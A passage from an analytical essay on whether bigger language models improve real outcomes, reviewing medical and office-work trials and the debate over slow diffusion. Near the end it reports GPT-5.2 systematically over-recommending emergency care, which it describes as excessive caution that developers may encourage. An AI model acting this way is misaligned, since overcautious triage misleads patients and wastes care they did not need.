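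In the three cases with a large model, clinicians ignored much of its output, although reviewers had rated most of the sampled advice from AI Consult and SHAKED as appropriate. One possible explanation is that the models were good enough and the people using them were the problem. Two experiments have tested this by comparing a model's own answers with those of people using it.

### The same model with and without its users

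*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial from the end of 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

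Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases, and its lead over unaided doctors had a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their prompt beforehand, while nine of the 25 doctors with access had used a language model at most once before. Clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but nobody tested either explanation.

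For the second experiment, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 British adults in 2024 and gave them written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a comparison group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search.

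| Measure | Model alone | People with the model | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: diagnostic reasoning score | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Bean and colleagues: named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | a little under half |
| Bean and colleagues: chose the right action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | no significant difference |

The "little under half" is calculated from the published odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times as high in the comparison group. People using these models therefore did worse than people without them.

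Some of the models' knowledge was lost in their conversations with users, and more was lost between those conversations and the users' final answers. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they received the whole scenario, but in only 69% of their conversations with users. Fewer than 35% of users included one in their final answer.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Users also had trouble recognising good advice. Across all the conversations, about 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly better, at 39%.

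Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that the AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). That is only part of the explanation, because the models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Doctors also ask patients about their symptoms, because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter.

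Tests without human participants would have missed the problem. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on matched exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Language models playing patients in place of the human participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did.

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with the models of 2026. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) is closer to current use. It ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026 and compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with AI agents designed to help patients prepare for an appointment. But it tested the design of the assistant, so it can't show whether a larger model would help.

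### Changing only the size of the model

A direct test of scaling would randomly assign users to models of different sizes but similar training, and keep the task, the data and the software around the model the same. If users' results improved with size, too little scale would explain part of the earlier failure. If the model's answers improved but users' results didn't, the problem would be how people and the model work together. If neither improved, the result would count against scaling, at least for that task.

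No army or hospital appears to have published such a test. The nearest equivalent is a study of office work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

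On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged a grade of 3.52 and people with it averaged 4.34. The models' own answers improved steadily, by about half a grade for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. But people using the models scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. Their answers were better than the weakest models' and much worse than the best models', even though submitting one of the best models' answers unchanged would probably have earned them the bonus.

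Merali concludes that users made good drafts worse. Another possibility is that users never saw drafts that good, because they gave the model less of the task or worse instructions than the researcher did. Either way, larger models produced better answers, but users did not hand in better work.

The results for speed are less clear. Participants finished about 8% faster for each year newer their model was. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 6% less time, but the p-value was 0.31, which implies a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more. The paper attributes 56% of the yearly improvement in speed to compute, but this figure is just as uncertain.

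A better model can still improve people's work. An earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an experiment with 300 professional translators, in which a tenfold increase in compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The results may differ because a translator can check a draft against the original sentence by sentence, while a consultant has nothing comparable for checking a report.

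Medical studies have compared newer and older models only when the models answer without users, and the results are mixed. In *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, GPT-5 answered 87.6% of the exam questions for kidney specialists correctly, and GPT-4o answered 69.9%. But in the radiology test *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, the reasoning model o3 scored 0.33 points higher than GPT-4o on teaching cases with selected images and only 0.02 points higher on real clinical cases.

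ChatGPT's advice on when to seek care has not clearly improved with newer models. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, collected 45 descriptions of symptoms that real people had posted online. They asked 22 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, whether each person needed emergency care, an ordinary appointment or no care, and repeated each question ten times. The most accurate model, o1-mini from 2024, scored 74%. A program that always recommended an ordinary appointment would have scored 67%.

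GPT-5.2 did worse than that program. In its reasoning mode it made 217 errors in 450 answers, and in all but one of them it recommended more urgent care than the person needed. It recommended emergency care in at least 86 of the 300 answers where an ordinary appointment was right. This looks more like excessive caution than ignorance, and caution depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. Bean and colleagues note that developers may have an incentive to make general-purpose models cautious. The set contained only two emergencies, so it provides little evidence of how often models make the more dangerous mistake of recommending care that is not urgent enough. Newer models still make that mistake. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models tested on patients' questions about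 breathing problems, but that all three sometimes underestimated the urgency.

Newer models did better on a test that required asking questions, the skill that the models in the British experiment needed. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases in which they had to request information one item at a time. Accuracy correlated with release date (0.51) and with how much of the available information a model gathered (0.69). Release date accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. Newer models also differ from older ones in method as well as scale, so none of these medical tests isolates the effect of size.

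### The case that benefits come late

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known explanation of why capable AI might bring little benefit at first. It separates progress in AI methods from building useful products and from the time people and organisations take to change how they work. That change can be very slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The usual comparison is with electric power. Factory owners gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *why i think ai take off is relatively slow*, says that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster.

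Some of the medical evidence fits this explanation well. At Penda, AI Consult prevented more errors after the company sped it up and coached its clinicians, even though the model was no more capable. The Swedish screening programme reorganised the radiologists' work around the software. Military officials make a similar argument. Mitchell reports that Keith Hardiman of the US Air Force rejected the suggestion that suppliers had promised too much and said "we're maturing".

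AI can spread quickly and still be slow to bring benefits, because opening a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that people had taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer.

A more serious objection is that slow adaptation can excuse any failure, because supporters can credit the AI when a project succeeds and blame the institution when it fails. The explanation becomes testable only if they say in advance which change should produce the benefit. At an English hospital, for instance, they could predict that faster X-ray reports will shorten the time to diagnosis once patients can have a CT scan the same day. Armed forces would need to keep much better records. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, told O'Connor that nobody can say whether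 AI tools make things better or worse unless someone assesses the effects of the operations that use them.

### The case that the failures count

The opposing view is that coping with missing information, awkward software and distracted colleagues is part of general capability. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called slow diffusion an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities. Borrowing a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he argued that a true general AI should be able to join an economy as skilled and enterprising immigrants do, almost at once and without waiting for institutions to adapt.

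Patel also described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many such small tasks. People are valuable because they can learn these tasks from a little feedback, without separate training for each. In his view, models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

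He pointed to revenue as evidence. Office and professional workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI developers' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached an annual revenue rate of $100 billion, which narrowed the gap a great deal but was still at least a hundred times less than those wages. Revenue is an imperfect measure because competition could keep the price of AI far below the value of its work.

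This view is persuasive about only some failures. One way to tell which is to imagine a capable person in the system's place, with the same information and powers. A radiologist who could only reorder the queue of X-rays would not have shortened the wait for a CT scan either, so that result doesn't count against AI. A doctor talking to the participants in the British experiment would have asked about the missing symptoms, so that failure does count against the three models.

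Other cases are harder to judge. An officer who saw only the database entry for Minab would have repeated its error, but one with recent satellite images might have noticed the school. The Pentagon has not disclosed what information Claude had access to or what anyone asked it to check. At Penda, clinicians might have ignored a human adviser who interrupted them as often as AI Consult did, or they might have listened to a persuasive senior colleague.

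A failed deployment can show that a particular model was not general AI, but few people claimed that GPT-4o was. The strong claim for scaling is about what larger successors will be able to do. It would weaken if successive models kept failing at the same job in the same way as training compute grew. The flat scores for care-seeking advice come closest to that pattern, but Kopka and colleagues compared models that differed in training as well as scale. A developer might also correct much of GPT-5.2's excessive caution without making the model larger. None of the models that Epoch tried on its own work met the standard it expects of an employee, and repeating that test with their successors would show whether the shortfall shrinks.
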